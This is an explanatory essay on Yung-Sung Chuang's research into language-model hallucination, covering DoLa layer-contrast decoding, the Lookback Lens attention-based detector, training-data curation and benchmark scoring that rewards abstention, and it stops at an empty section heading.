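# Yung-Sung Chuang on hallucination in language models: internal knowledge, given context and citation

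## Two kinds of hallucination, and why Chuang treats them as a reliability problem

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Its hallucinations are statements that are false, or unsupported by the source they should be based on, but read as fluently and confidently as the rest of its output. For example, a model may write that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, or cite a real paper for a claim that the paper contradicts.

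Yung-Sung Chuang worked on this problem as a doctoral student under James Glass at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). His account is set out in his thesis, *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), and three earlier first-author papers: DoLa (2023), a method for choosing words; Lookback Lens (2024), a hallucination detector; and SelfCite (2025), a method for producing citations.

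### How a model produces text

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From a sequence of tokens it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this one comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, each conditional on everything before it:

P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to make the text of a large corpus as probable as possible. This objective does not account for whether the text is true, so it trains the model to predict both facts and popular mistakes.

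Most current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. LLaMA-7B, a Meta model that Chuang used in several experiments, has 32 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which let the current position use information from earlier ones. A head compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at every position so far, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average information from the positions. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

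Decoding turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model adds the new token to the sequence and predicts again, so every later prediction depends on what it has already written, including any mistakes.

Facts can enter this process from the model's weights, which store what it learned in training, or from the context, which is the documents or conversation that accompany the request. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds relevant documents and adds them to the context so that the model does not need to have memorised the answer.

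### Errors from the weights and errors against the text

Chuang classifies hallucinations by these two routes. In a parametric hallucination, the model departs from real-world facts because its weights store the relevant knowledge weakly or not at all. He also includes cases where the weights hold the fact but decoding fails to bring it out. One of his test questions is when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. With no document to consult, LLaMA-33B answered 4 July 1776, but the correct date is 2 August.

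We should expect some errors of this kind on statistical grounds alone. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't infer from patterns in the data. After pretraining, the first stage of training on a large corpus, a model should get wrong at least about the share of such facts that occur exactly once in its data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, it should get about 20% or more wrong. The reasoning comes from an old statistical estimator that uses the proportion of items seen just once to estimate how much a sample has missed. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

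A contextual hallucination departs from facts stated in the context. In Chuang's invented example, a news article reports that a company's revenue fell 15% in the third quarter of 2023, but a model's summary of the article reports growth. The model could have avoided this error without having memorised the company's accounts, because the article gave the figure.

Surveys of the field make a similar division. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes hallucinations as content inconsistent with real-world facts or with user inputs, two categories usually called factuality and faithfulness. This scheme classifies errors by what the output disagrees with, while Chuang classifies them by where the knowledge should have come from. The two schemes mostly agree, but they differ when the document itself is wrong. A model that accurately summarises a mistaken article makes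 a factual error, but the error fits neither of Chuang's types because it did not come from the model's weights and the article supports it. He sets such cases aside by assuming that the context contains the correct facts, which retrieval systems do not guarantee.

Chuang's distinction comes more directly from Simhi and colleagues, who separated closed-book hallucination, where the model relies on memory, from open-book hallucination, where it has a text to work from. Chuang renames the open-book type "contextual" for clarity. He disagrees with them about test material. They used a dataset in which documents contradict the model's memory, whereas he wanted to study the errors LLaMA-2 naturally makes when it summarises documents or answers questions from them, whether or not memory interferes.

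His distinction is also least clear in those conflicts between memory and document. Suppose the context includes an article that dates the signing to 2 August, and the model still answers 4 July. This is by definition a contextual hallucination because the answer contradicts the text, but the false date came from the model's weights. Chuang argues that the two types need different remedies, because context reaches the output through attention while stored facts emerge across the layers. Here both are involved, so classifying the error identifies the source the model should have followed but is less help in deciding what to repair. A method that amplifies stored knowledge might well amplify the wrong date.

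Other errors also fit the division poorly. In ten trials run by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. They count this as an "intrinsic" hallucination, one that contradicts the prompt. The word was in the context, so Chuang's second type seems to apply, but the error has little to do with neglecting a document, because the model receives tokens and has to work out the letters. Logical inconsistency, which Chuang mentions in his general definition of hallucination, has no obvious place in either type. The division is not exhaustive, but it works well enough as a guide to where to look for a remedy.

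### How the framing changed

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) used a narrower definition in *DoLa*, whose abstract describes hallucination as content that "deviates from facts seen during pretraining". The thesis drops the reference to pretraining and speaks simply of real-world facts. This is less of a departure than the abstracts suggest, because the introduction to *DoLa* already referred to "real-world facts observed during pretraining". But under the thesis's definition, a false statement counts as a hallucination even if its subject was absent from the training data. The wider definition lets Chuang count a fourth project, a way of curating training data for models that match images to text, as prevention of parametric hallucination.

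Chuang's talk at MIT's Embodied Intelligence seminar, "Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Decoding, Detection, and Citation", was organised around methods rather than the two types of hallucination. The abstract, in MIT CSAIL's *Embodied Intelligence (EI) Joint Seminar Presentation*, presents DoLa, Lookback Lens and SelfCite as complementary approaches and identifies each by what it does. He recommended them there as lightweight and scalable. The MIT CSAIL calendar dates the talk to 24 April 2025. An earlier talk, on Lookback Lens alone, took place on 13 November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, according to Underline (2024), which hosts conference presentations.

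By the time of his defence, Chuang was grouping his work by three kinds of knowledge. The abstract in MIT CSAIL's *[Thesis Defense] Yung-Sung Chuang* lists parametric, contextual and attribution knowledge, with one method for each, and leaves out the image-text project. The thesis itself replaces these three dimensions with two types of hallucination, includes four methods, and moves citation under the contextual type.

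Dropping attribution as a third category makes sense because a correct answer without a citation is not a hallucination. But the new arrangement has a drawback, since Chuang also says that users need evidence even when the content is correct. Citation therefore differs from the other methods in that it helps readers find the errors that remain, whether or not it also reduces their number.

### The lower bound

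In the thesis's closing remarks, Chuang explains why finding errors matters so much. He writes that the hard mathematics problems a model can solve describe its upper bound, but deployment depends on its lower bound, meaning its worst-case behaviour, its rate of rare errors, and how confidently it can be wrong. He compares this to a wooden barrel, which holds water only up to its shortest stave. He concludes that such systems "remain toys rather than tools" as long as there is a nontrivial chance of confident falsehood.

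Whether occasional errors make a system unreliable depends on how easy they are to notice. Conventional software usually fails visibly, with a crash or an error message, but a language model states hallucinations in the same tone as correct answers, so users can't tell which statements to check. Chuang argues that even if a model hallucinated only 1% of the time, people would have to verify its output every time, and it would save much less labour than it was supposed to.

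This goes too far as a claim about tools in general. People rely on fallible instruments and colleagues all the time, provided they know roughly how often these fail and can catch the failures that matter. Whether the claim holds depends on how hard the model's output is to check. If a test suite or a proof checker can test the output, a confident error may waste a few seconds, and some of the mathematics that Chuang assigns to the upper bound is of this sort. Treatment recommendations and legal briefs have no such checker, and courts have already sanctioned attorneys who filed AI-generated briefs citing cases that do not exist. His argument seems right for work like that, and it also explains why a thesis about hallucination should spend a chapter on citations, which make checking easier.

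The error rates Chuang quotes are for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and are now out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and Live in the Future reported that it answered 57% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. That was the highest score up to then, but the model also had a high hallucination rate: on nearly nine in ten of the questions it failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Out of 100 questions, it got about 57 right and some 38 wrong, and declined to answer only a handful. The benchmark deliberately asks hard questions, so nobody should expect 38 errors per 100 in ordinary use, but the result shows how rarely the model declined when it couldn't answer correctly.

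### Paying for "I don't know"

Chuang blames this behaviour partly on scoring. Most benchmarks count only correct answers, so "I don't know" earns the same zero as a mistake, and a guess with any chance of success is worth making. He proposes giving, for example, 0 points for abstaining and −1 for a confident error, with a correct answer still worth 1. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which beats abstaining only when p is above 50%.

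On this scale, GPT-5.5's score falls from 57 points to about 19. A model with the same knowledge that declined every question it would have got wrong would keep all 57, even though the two models have the same accuracy. A model that always abstained would never hallucinate, but it would score zero.

The proposal comes from Kalai and colleagues, who state it for any confidence threshold t. If an error loses t/(1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (they print 2, apparently by mistake), and 9 for 90%. Abstaining scores 0, and answering has the following average scores.

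| Chance of being right | Error costs 0 | Error costs 1 | Error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

They want the instructions to state the threshold, as some national exams state their penalties, because otherwise the best policy depends on a number the test-taker has to guess. They also want mainstream benchmarks to do this, because a few separate hallucination tests will not outweigh leaderboards that reward bluffing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers strictly as right or wrong. Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search is inconclusive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since published a version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes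 hallucinations*. In *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary of the work, OpenAI rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that models can abstain.

To abstain at the right times, a model must be able to estimate how likely it is to be correct, and ordinary training can make that estimate less reliable. Chuang's second source on this point is *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Yoon Kim and Jacob Andreas, the two readers of his thesis. The team used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn more reward more likely, to train a model to state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with every answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy.

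At full confidence, the reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, as in Chuang's example. A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore loses 0.4 on average at full confidence, but gains 0.09 on average at a confidence of 0.3. The average reward is highest when q equals the true probability, and among answers with honest confidences, the one most likely to be right earns the most. The reward therefore gives no incentive to produce deliberately bad answers that are certain to be wrong.

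The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so a well-calibrated model should report lower confidence when the evidence is missing. With ordinary correctness rewards, the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points. With the new reward, the gap was 3 points. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% with the ordinary one, so Chuang's summary that such models become "both more accurate and better calibrated" overstates the result of this test. The summary better fits the average over six other datasets, where the new reward raised accuracy from 53.9% to 56.2%. It also cut the confidence gap on those datasets from 46 points to 21,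 but a gap that size means the model's stated confidence would still often mislead users on unfamiliar questions.

*RL-ARC* (2026) continues this line of research by combining a similar Brier-based reward with confidence statements taken from the model's reasoning as well as its answer. Both approaches change the model's weights. Chuang's own remedy for confident guessing therefore differs from most of his methods, such as DoLa and Lookback Lens, which leave the weights unchanged.

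## Errors from internal knowledge: contrasting layers, and what only training can fix

A model sometimes gets a fact wrong even though its weights contain the right one. Chuang's method for these cases, DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers), compares the model's final prediction with its prediction at an earlier layer and favours the tokens whose probability rose most between the two.

### How DoLa chooses a token

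A model normally converts only the last layer's vector into token probabilities. The same conversion gives usable predictions from earlier layers because the vector changes gradually between layers. Chuang tried this on LLaMA-7B while it answered a question about the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize. For the word "Nobel", which the model could copy from the question, the prediction had settled by layer 20 of 32. For the last digit of 1986, the year of the prize, it was still changing after layer 30. He inferred that the model settles easy words earlier and that late layers add the factual knowledge needed for names and dates. The example doesn't fit this pattern perfectly, since the prediction for "was" changed almost as much after layer 30 as the one for the digit.

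DoLa turns this observation into a procedure, which it repeats for every new token:

1. Compute the next-token probabilities q_N from the final layer N, and q_j from each early layer j in a set of candidates.
2. Pick the early layer M whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the two distributions and calculates how far each lies from that average. It is zero when they are identical.
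3. Drop every token whose final-layer probability is below 0.1 times the highest.
4. Score each remaining token by log(q_N / q_M).
5. Apply softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and choose the next token from those.

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Washington State. The example is Chuang's, but the numbers are invented, and each city name counts as one token.

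| Token | Final layer | Early layer | Ratio | DoLa's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Spokane | 0.04 | 0.001 | 40 | dropped |

Greedy decoding would answer Seattle, a famous city that looks plausible from the start. DoLa answers Olympia because Olympia's probability rose eightfold between the two layers. Spokane's ratio is even higher, but only because its early probability was tiny, and the cut-off of 0.05 removes it. Softmax undoes the logarithm, so Olympia's final probability is its ratio divided by the sum of the remaining ratios, which is 8/9.

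The cut-off also protects easy tokens, which may have a high probability in both layers and so a low ratio. But it protects confident mistakes in the same way. If the top token has a probability above 10/11, or about 91%, the other tokens together have less than a tenth of that, so step 3 removes them all and DoLa keeps the model's first choice even when it is wrong.

### Results on the first LLaMA models

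Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa mainly on Meta's first LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The largest gains came on TruthfulQA, a set of questions likely to elicit common misconceptions. They used a fine-tuned GPT-3 to classify whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, so the main score multiplies the percentages of truthful and informative answers. The table gives each score without DoLa and then with it.

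| Model | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26.9 → 40.8 | 30.4 → 42.1 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 32.4 → 44.6 | 38.8 → 48.8 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 49.1 | 62.5 → 56.4 | 38.1 → 8.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 34.8 → 49.2 | 50.2 → 54.3 | 19.1 → 4.8 |

The combined score rose by 12 to 17 points. Gains were smaller on other benchmarks. Scores rose by up to about 4 points on FACTOR, where the model picks the factually correct continuation of a passage from four options, and by 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA, which needs several steps of reasoning. DoLa also corrected LLaMA-33B's date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence. Decoding took only 1 to 8% longer.

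DoLa lowered the 33B model's truthful score. When asked about the effects of red shoes, the original model declined to comment, but with DoLa it claimed that red shoes make it harder to hide. If we count every refusal as truthful, as the judge does, the original model gave about 24 truthful answers and 38 false ones per 100 questions, and with DoLa it gave about 48 and 44. That looks like an improvement if a false answer does as much harm as a truthful one does good. But DoLa makes things worse once the harm is about four times the good, as it easily could be in medicine or law.

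DoLa failed on GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model with 335 million parameters. Its accuracy on the news part of FACTOR fell from 41.0% to 22.2%, which is worse than guessing among four options. Chuang suspects that small models know too little for their layers to differ usefully.

The best candidate layers also depend on the task. The upper layers worked best on TruthfulQA, and the lower ones on FACTOR and the reasoning tasks. Chuang's explanation is that TruthfulQA's short answers consist mostly of key facts, while longer texts contain many ordinary words that don't need a late-layer contrast. So although DoLa needs no training data, users need some validation data to choose a range of layers.

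### Does it work on newer models?

The most thorough independent test found little benefit outside the original models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried DoLa on ten models from seven families, using the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and the news part of FACTOR. They searched over layer ranges and cut-offs for each model. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo did not improve at all, and Llama 2 hardly did. Qwen 2 72B's accuracy at picking the single right answer fell from 44% to 39%. Only the first LLaMA and Pythia, another early family, gained clearly, and Pythia's FACTOR score fell.

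They also found that the original multiple-choice evaluation had left out step 5. Without softmax, the scores are not log-probabilities, and adding them up can favour or penalise an answer for its length. On a measure that allows several correct answers, LLaMA-7B rose from 41% to 64% under the original calculation. With softmax it reached 52%, a gain about half the size.

A later rerun by Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, was more favourable. It followed DoLa's own evaluation protocol and found TruthfulQA gains on Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B as well as the first LLaMA models. On Mistral, single-answer accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.1%, whereas Da Silva and colleagues saw no change on the same model. The missing softmax is an obvious possible cause of the discrepancy, but it had made no difference to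 single-answer accuracy on LLaMA-7B, so it may not be the only one.

Multiple choice is an indirect test, because the model only scores answers that someone else wrote. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), *DSVD* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Listen to the Layers* (Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues, 2026) each propose a rival method and use DoLa as a baseline for free-form answers. The table shows their combined TruthfulQA scores. Absolute scores differ between teams, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

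| Model | Tested by | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yu and colleagues | 37.3 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Subbalakshmi and colleagues | 37.8 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Guo and colleagues | 49.7 | 51.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Subbalakshmi and colleagues | 49.9 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Guo and colleagues | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Subbalakshmi and colleagues | 42.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Subbalakshmi and colleagues | 42.7 | 27.5 |
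| Qwen2.5-32B | Subbalakshmi and colleagues | 52.2 | 34.3 |

Llama 3 models still gain, but the larger gain, in the first row, repeats the LLaMA-33B pattern. The share of truthful answers fell from 88.9% to 79.1%, while the share of informative ones rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. Yu and colleagues found almost no change on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which test ordinary factual knowledge. Qwen instead refused more often, with refusals on the 14B model rising from 22.5% to 54.5%. DoLa seems to change a model's willingness to answer at least as much as its accuracy, and whether the model becomes more or less willing depends on the model.

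Guo and colleagues also report a large gain for Llama 2, from 31.9 to 41.4. But their truthful and informative scores with DoLa, 42.1% and 98.3%, are identical to those Chuang and colleagues had published for the original LLaMA-7B. I leave the Llama 2 result out of the table because it may not be a new measurement.

These teams had an interest in beating DoLa, and Subbalakshmi and colleagues used its upper-layer setting throughout instead of choosing a range for each task. DoLa might have done better in some of the comparisons with better tuning. But Da Silva and colleagues, who had no rival method to promote, did tune it and still found little benefit.

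Contrasting layers also added more time than in the original tests. Sakai and colleagues measured a 24% increase on LLaMA-7B, and the speeds that the Yu and Subbalakshmi teams report for Llama 3.1 imply increases of 16% and 19%, respectively.

### Does the explanation hold?

DoLa can only help if the right answer gains more than the wrong one after the early layer. Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of both answers across the layers and found that in most models they stay close to zero and then rise sharply at the same layer. Suppose that in the earlier example both Seattle and Olympia had an early probability of 0.001. Their ratios would be 500 and 400, so Seattle would still win after dividing by the early layer.

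Yu and colleagues found a similar problem in Llama-3.1-8B. Across 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the early layer's distribution was almost uniform over the vocabulary. On average, fewer than one of its top 25 tokens was among the final layer's top 25. Contrasting the final layer with a perfectly uniform distribution would leave the ranking of tokens unchanged. That fits the flat TriviaQA result but does not explain the large shift on TruthfulQA. The early layers may behave differently on those questions, or the shift may come from the penalty on repeated words that usually accompanies DoLa.

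DoLa's dynamic layer selection also varies less than its name suggests. Sakai and colleagues found that on LLaMA-7B, DoLa picked layer 16, the lowest available, in over 80% of TruthfulQA cases. Chuang showed on FACTOR that choosing layers at random does worse than DoLa, but a fixed low layer might do nearly as well if the range of candidate layers is right.

Nobody has established why the first LLaMA models respond so much better. Da Silva and colleagues wondered whether newer training recipes, which add a second stage on higher-quality text, make answers emerge in later layers. But OLMo's published training checkpoints show that the jump in late layers was already there early in the first stage. Facts may build up gradually across the layers in some older models, but that is not a safe assumption about transformers in general.

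### The case for leaving the weights alone

Inference-time methods work on existing models. Anyone who can run a model with access to its internals can try one without paying for training or risking permanent damage to the weights, and can switch it off if it doesn't help. DoLa also needs no labelled examples. On LLaMA-7B it scored 40.8 on TruthfulQA, close to the 43.5 of inference-time intervention, a method that uses labelled answers to decide which attention heads to adjust.

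A method that leaves a model's weights unchanged can still change its abilities. When Subbalakshmi and colleagues applied DoLa to CodeLlama-7B, the share of programming problems it solved fell from 32% to 14%. Users therefore need to test such a method on everything they want the model to do, which makes it less convenient.

DoLa also does little to reduce confident errors, the kind that worry Chuang most. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted wrong answers to which LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct gave an average token probability of at least 95%. DoLa reduced them from 324 to 297 (8.3%) while keeping 97% of the correct answers. That was the best result among the five inference-time methods they tried, which included asking the model to correct itself and taking a vote over ten answers. They attribute DoLa's limited effect to changes in the late layers, but the cut-off in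 step 3 already makes a small effect likely, since it prevents DoLa from replacing a token with a probability above 91%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that confident errors have to be fixed in training. They found 10 to 35 times as many of these errors in instruction-tuned models as in their base models. Part of the increase comes from the chat format. When they removed it, about half of the increase remained in Mistral-7B, a third in Qwen3-8B and a seventh in LLaMA-3-8B. But their results with training so far don't justify dismissing decoding methods. They modified the training objective to limit how far preference training can push a preferred answer above a rejected one. This cut confident errors by 35% relative to the standard objective, but only after eight passes over the data, by which time standard training had made the model much worse. After one pass, the reduction was between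 2% and 11%, no better than DoLa's.

### Facts that the model never learned

Chuang acknowledges that no decoding method can bring out a fact that is not in the weights, and that DoLa cannot correct misinformation a model learned in training. He therefore turns to pretraining data in MetaCLIP 2, the thesis's fourth project.

MetaCLIP 2 is a recipe for training CLIP models, which place images and captions in a shared space so that a picture is close to its description. Developers usually train these models on English captions only, which excludes about half of the web's material. Some things that are well documented in other languages are therefore rare or absent in the training data. Chuang and his co-workers used Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary-like database, to extend the lists of concepts that guide data selection to more than 300 languages. The lists help balance the data so that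 common subjects do not crowd out rare ones.

On a test of landmarks from around the world, the model trained on English-only data reached 52.8% accuracy and the one trained on worldwide data reached 69.0%. In another example, both models saw a picture of a mountain nyala, an Ethiopian antelope. The English-only model chose "buffalo", while the worldwide model got it right. The question was in English, so a failure to understand the language doesn't explain the difference.

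Chuang presents the landmark result as proof that the gap comes from curation and not from a scarcity of data. But in the thesis, the English-only model was trained on 13 billion image-text pairs and the worldwide one on 29 billion, and the landmark scores appear to come from these two models. The extra pairs made room for non-English material without reducing the English part. That is a sensible way to build a good model, but it mixes the effect of broader data with that of longer training. I still expect coverage to explain much of the gap, because a model cannot learn about a landmark from more passes over English captions that never mention it. Training a worldwide model on 13 billion pairs would be a cleaner test of how much coverage matters.

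Adding the worldwide data made a smaller model's English performance worse, and only the larger model benefited from both the English and the worldwide data.

All of this evidence comes from models that match images to text and do not write answers. Chuang chose them because they train in days or weeks, while large language models take months, and because mismatches between picture and text are easy to spot. He also cites research linking a language model's ability to answer a factual question to the number of relevant documents in its training data. The principle therefore probably applies to language models too, but the 16-point gain is no basis for estimating how much a language model would hallucinate after similar curation.

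### Why not teach the facts afterwards?

Chuang advises against using fine-tuning to teach a model new facts. This advice is based on an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They questioned PaLM 2, a Google model, repeatedly to find out which facts it already knew, then fine-tuned it on question sets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned the unknown ones, it made more mistakes about things it had known before. They suggest that such training teaches a model to state things that its own knowledge doesn't support. Stopping the training early avoided much of the damage, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

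This is good evidence against fine-tuning on lists of unfamiliar questions and answers, but it doesn't show that later training can never add knowledge. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used a language model to expand a small collection of books and articles into a much larger body of text about the same people and ideas. After further training on that text, Llama 3 8B correctly answered more questions about the collection without access to it. This approach is closer to a small second pretraining than to ordinary fine-tuning. Chuang allows that something similar, a large amount of extra annotation and supervision, could change what a model has memorised.

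For most missing facts, he recommends retrieval instead. Adding a document to the context is cheaper than retraining, and the document can describe events after the training data ended. It also doesn't change the model's existing knowledge. The model still has to use the document correctly, and DoLa was not designed to ensure that.

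## Errors against a given text: detecting them from attention

A document reaches a model's output through attention, so Chuang hypothesized that hallucination is related to how much the model attends to the document compared with the words it has just written. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) built a detector on this idea and then used it to guide the model's writing.

### The lookback ratio

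At each step, the lookback ratio compares an attention head's weight on an average context token with its weight on an average generated token:

lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

Here A(context) is the head's mean weight per context token and A(new) is its mean weight per generated token. Suppose 100 context tokens receive a total weight of 0.6 and 10 generated tokens receive the other 0.4. The means are 0.006 and 0.04, so the ratio is 0.006/0.046, or about 0.13. The ratio is low even though most of the weight is on the context, because that weight is spread over ten times as many tokens. A head that weighted all 110 tokens equally would have a ratio of 0.5.

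LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the main model in the experiments, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every generated token yields 1,024 ratios. The detector averages each head's ratio over a passage. Logistic regression then multiplies each average by a learned coefficient, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability that the passage is factual. Training sets only the coefficients and the constant and leaves the language model unchanged.

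Because its input contains no words, the detector cannot directly distinguish a head's attention to the relevant sentence from attention to an irrelevant one. It also cannot check whether the model correctly interpreted the text it attended to. In Chuang's invented example of the company report, a model might attend closely to the sentence about falling revenue and still write that revenue grew.

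### How well it detects errors

To create training data, Chuang and his co-workers had the model summarise 1,000 news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with three documents, one of which contained the answer. GPT-4o then marked the unsupported parts of each response, which cost about $28. It labelled 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct.

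People who reviewed 70 of GPT-4o's judgements on summaries agreed with 68 (97%), but they saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement. In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) labelled similar data with GPT-4o, compared its labels on 75 examples with an expert's, and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The labels are probably usable, but probably more than 3% of them are wrong.

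The team tested the detector in two settings. In the first, it scores marked spans, whose start and end come from GPT-4o's annotations, so each span is either entirely hallucinated or entirely factual. These annotations aren't available while a model is still writing. In the second, the detector uses a sliding window to score every run of eight tokens, and a run counts as hallucinated if it overlaps an error.

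The table gives AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random factual passage above a random hallucinated one. Random guessing would score 50%. The rival detector uses hidden states (the vectors passed between layers) from layer 28.

| Trained on → tested on | Lookback Lens, marked spans | Hidden states, marked spans | Lookback Lens, sliding window | Hidden states, sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
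| Questions → questions | 91.2 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 97.3 |
| Summaries → summaries | 88.8 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 95.2 |
| Questions → summaries | 85.3 | 83.6 | 66.1 | 57.7 |
| Summaries → questions | 82.0 | 84.7 | 66.0 | 58.8 |

The 85% figure Chuang uses to sum up the detector in his thesis comes from the marked spans. With the sliding window, which a system needs while it is generating text, a detector moved to a new task ranks only about two pairs in three correctly. That is still better than a detector based on hidden states, which is much more accurate within a task but ranks only 56% to 59% of pairs correctly on a new one, depending on the layer.

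The hidden-state scores of 95 and 97 probably overstate how well that method works. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so a flexible detector can score very well if windows from the same response appear in both the training and test data. When Matys and colleagues tested hidden-state detectors on a new dataset for the same task, the detectors' scores fell from 94–98 to 68–74. Lookback Lens scored 75 and 70 on the same tests, so the advantage of hidden-state detectors may not extend beyond the dataset they were trained on.

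### Using the detector to guide writing

Guided decoding uses the lookback ratio to compare continuations several tokens long, because the ratio is the same for every candidate for a single next token: the model computes its attention before it picks one. The model samples eight continuations of eight tokens each, the detector scores them, and the best one is added to the text. These steps repeat until the response is finished.

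In one example, the model summarised an article about Beyoncé's earnings and invented a total of $100 million. Under guided decoding, a continuation with that figure scored 0.05, while one about her endorsement deals and surprise album scored 0.94.

The team trained the detector on CNN/Daily Mail summaries and tested it on 1,000 articles from XSum, another news dataset. Using it to choose continuations raised the share of summaries without hallucinations from 49.0% to 58.6%. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, reached 59.0% when used the same way, but it had been trained on about 731,000 examples.

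Choosing among the eight samples with hidden-state detectors left accuracy between 47.5% and 48.9%, so sampling alone does not explain the gain. The evaluation is still weakened by the use of GPT-4o both to label the training data and to grade the summaries, because the detector may have learned some of GPT-4o's quirks as a judge. Natural Questions avoids this problem by matching answers against a reference. Accuracy there rose from 71.2% to 74.2% with the attention-based detector, but hidden-state detectors reached 73.0% to 73.9%, so this result is little evidence that attention works better than hidden states.

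A detector trained on the 7B model also helped LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. The larger model's 1,600 attention heads have no obvious match to the smaller model's 1,024, so the researchers ran both models on the same texts and used linear regression to estimate the 7B ratios from the 13B ones. With the 7B detector, the larger model's XSum accuracy rose from 52.9% to 56.1%, compared with 57.9% for a detector trained on the 13B model. There was no gain when the task changed as well. On Natural Questions, the larger model scored 73.7% with the 7B detector trained on summaries and 74.0% with ordinary decoding.

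### Heads that predict truth when they look back less

Many heads have negative coefficients, which means that a lower lookback ratio on those heads raises the predicted chance that the text is factual. More attention to the source therefore doesn't always mean a more faithful answer. Both groups contribute to detection: on transfer from questions to summaries with marked spans, the 100 most positive heads alone scored 75.4 and the 100 most negative 74.4, while the 100 heads with the largest coefficients of either sign scored 82.8, close to the 85.3 of the full set.

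Chuang conjectures that the positive heads ground the text in its source, while the negative ones keep it consistent with what the model has already written. This is plausible, since a faithful summary also has to be consistent with itself. But the signs of the coefficients are weak evidence for the conjecture. Matys and colleagues found that attention features from different heads are strongly correlated, and a regression on correlated features can give one head a negative coefficient just to offset another. Chuang plotted one answer in which the negative heads attended slightly more to the source during the hallucinated part, but one example isn't enough to confirm it.

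Whichever explanation is right, total attention to the source is a poor measure of faithfulness. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which Chuang co-wrote, supports this with a different test. The researchers removed random parts of the input and measured how the model's output changed. Attention averaged over all heads estimated quite inaccurately which parts mattered, but learning a coefficient for each head worked about as well as repeating the removals for every new example.

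### Tests on other data and other models

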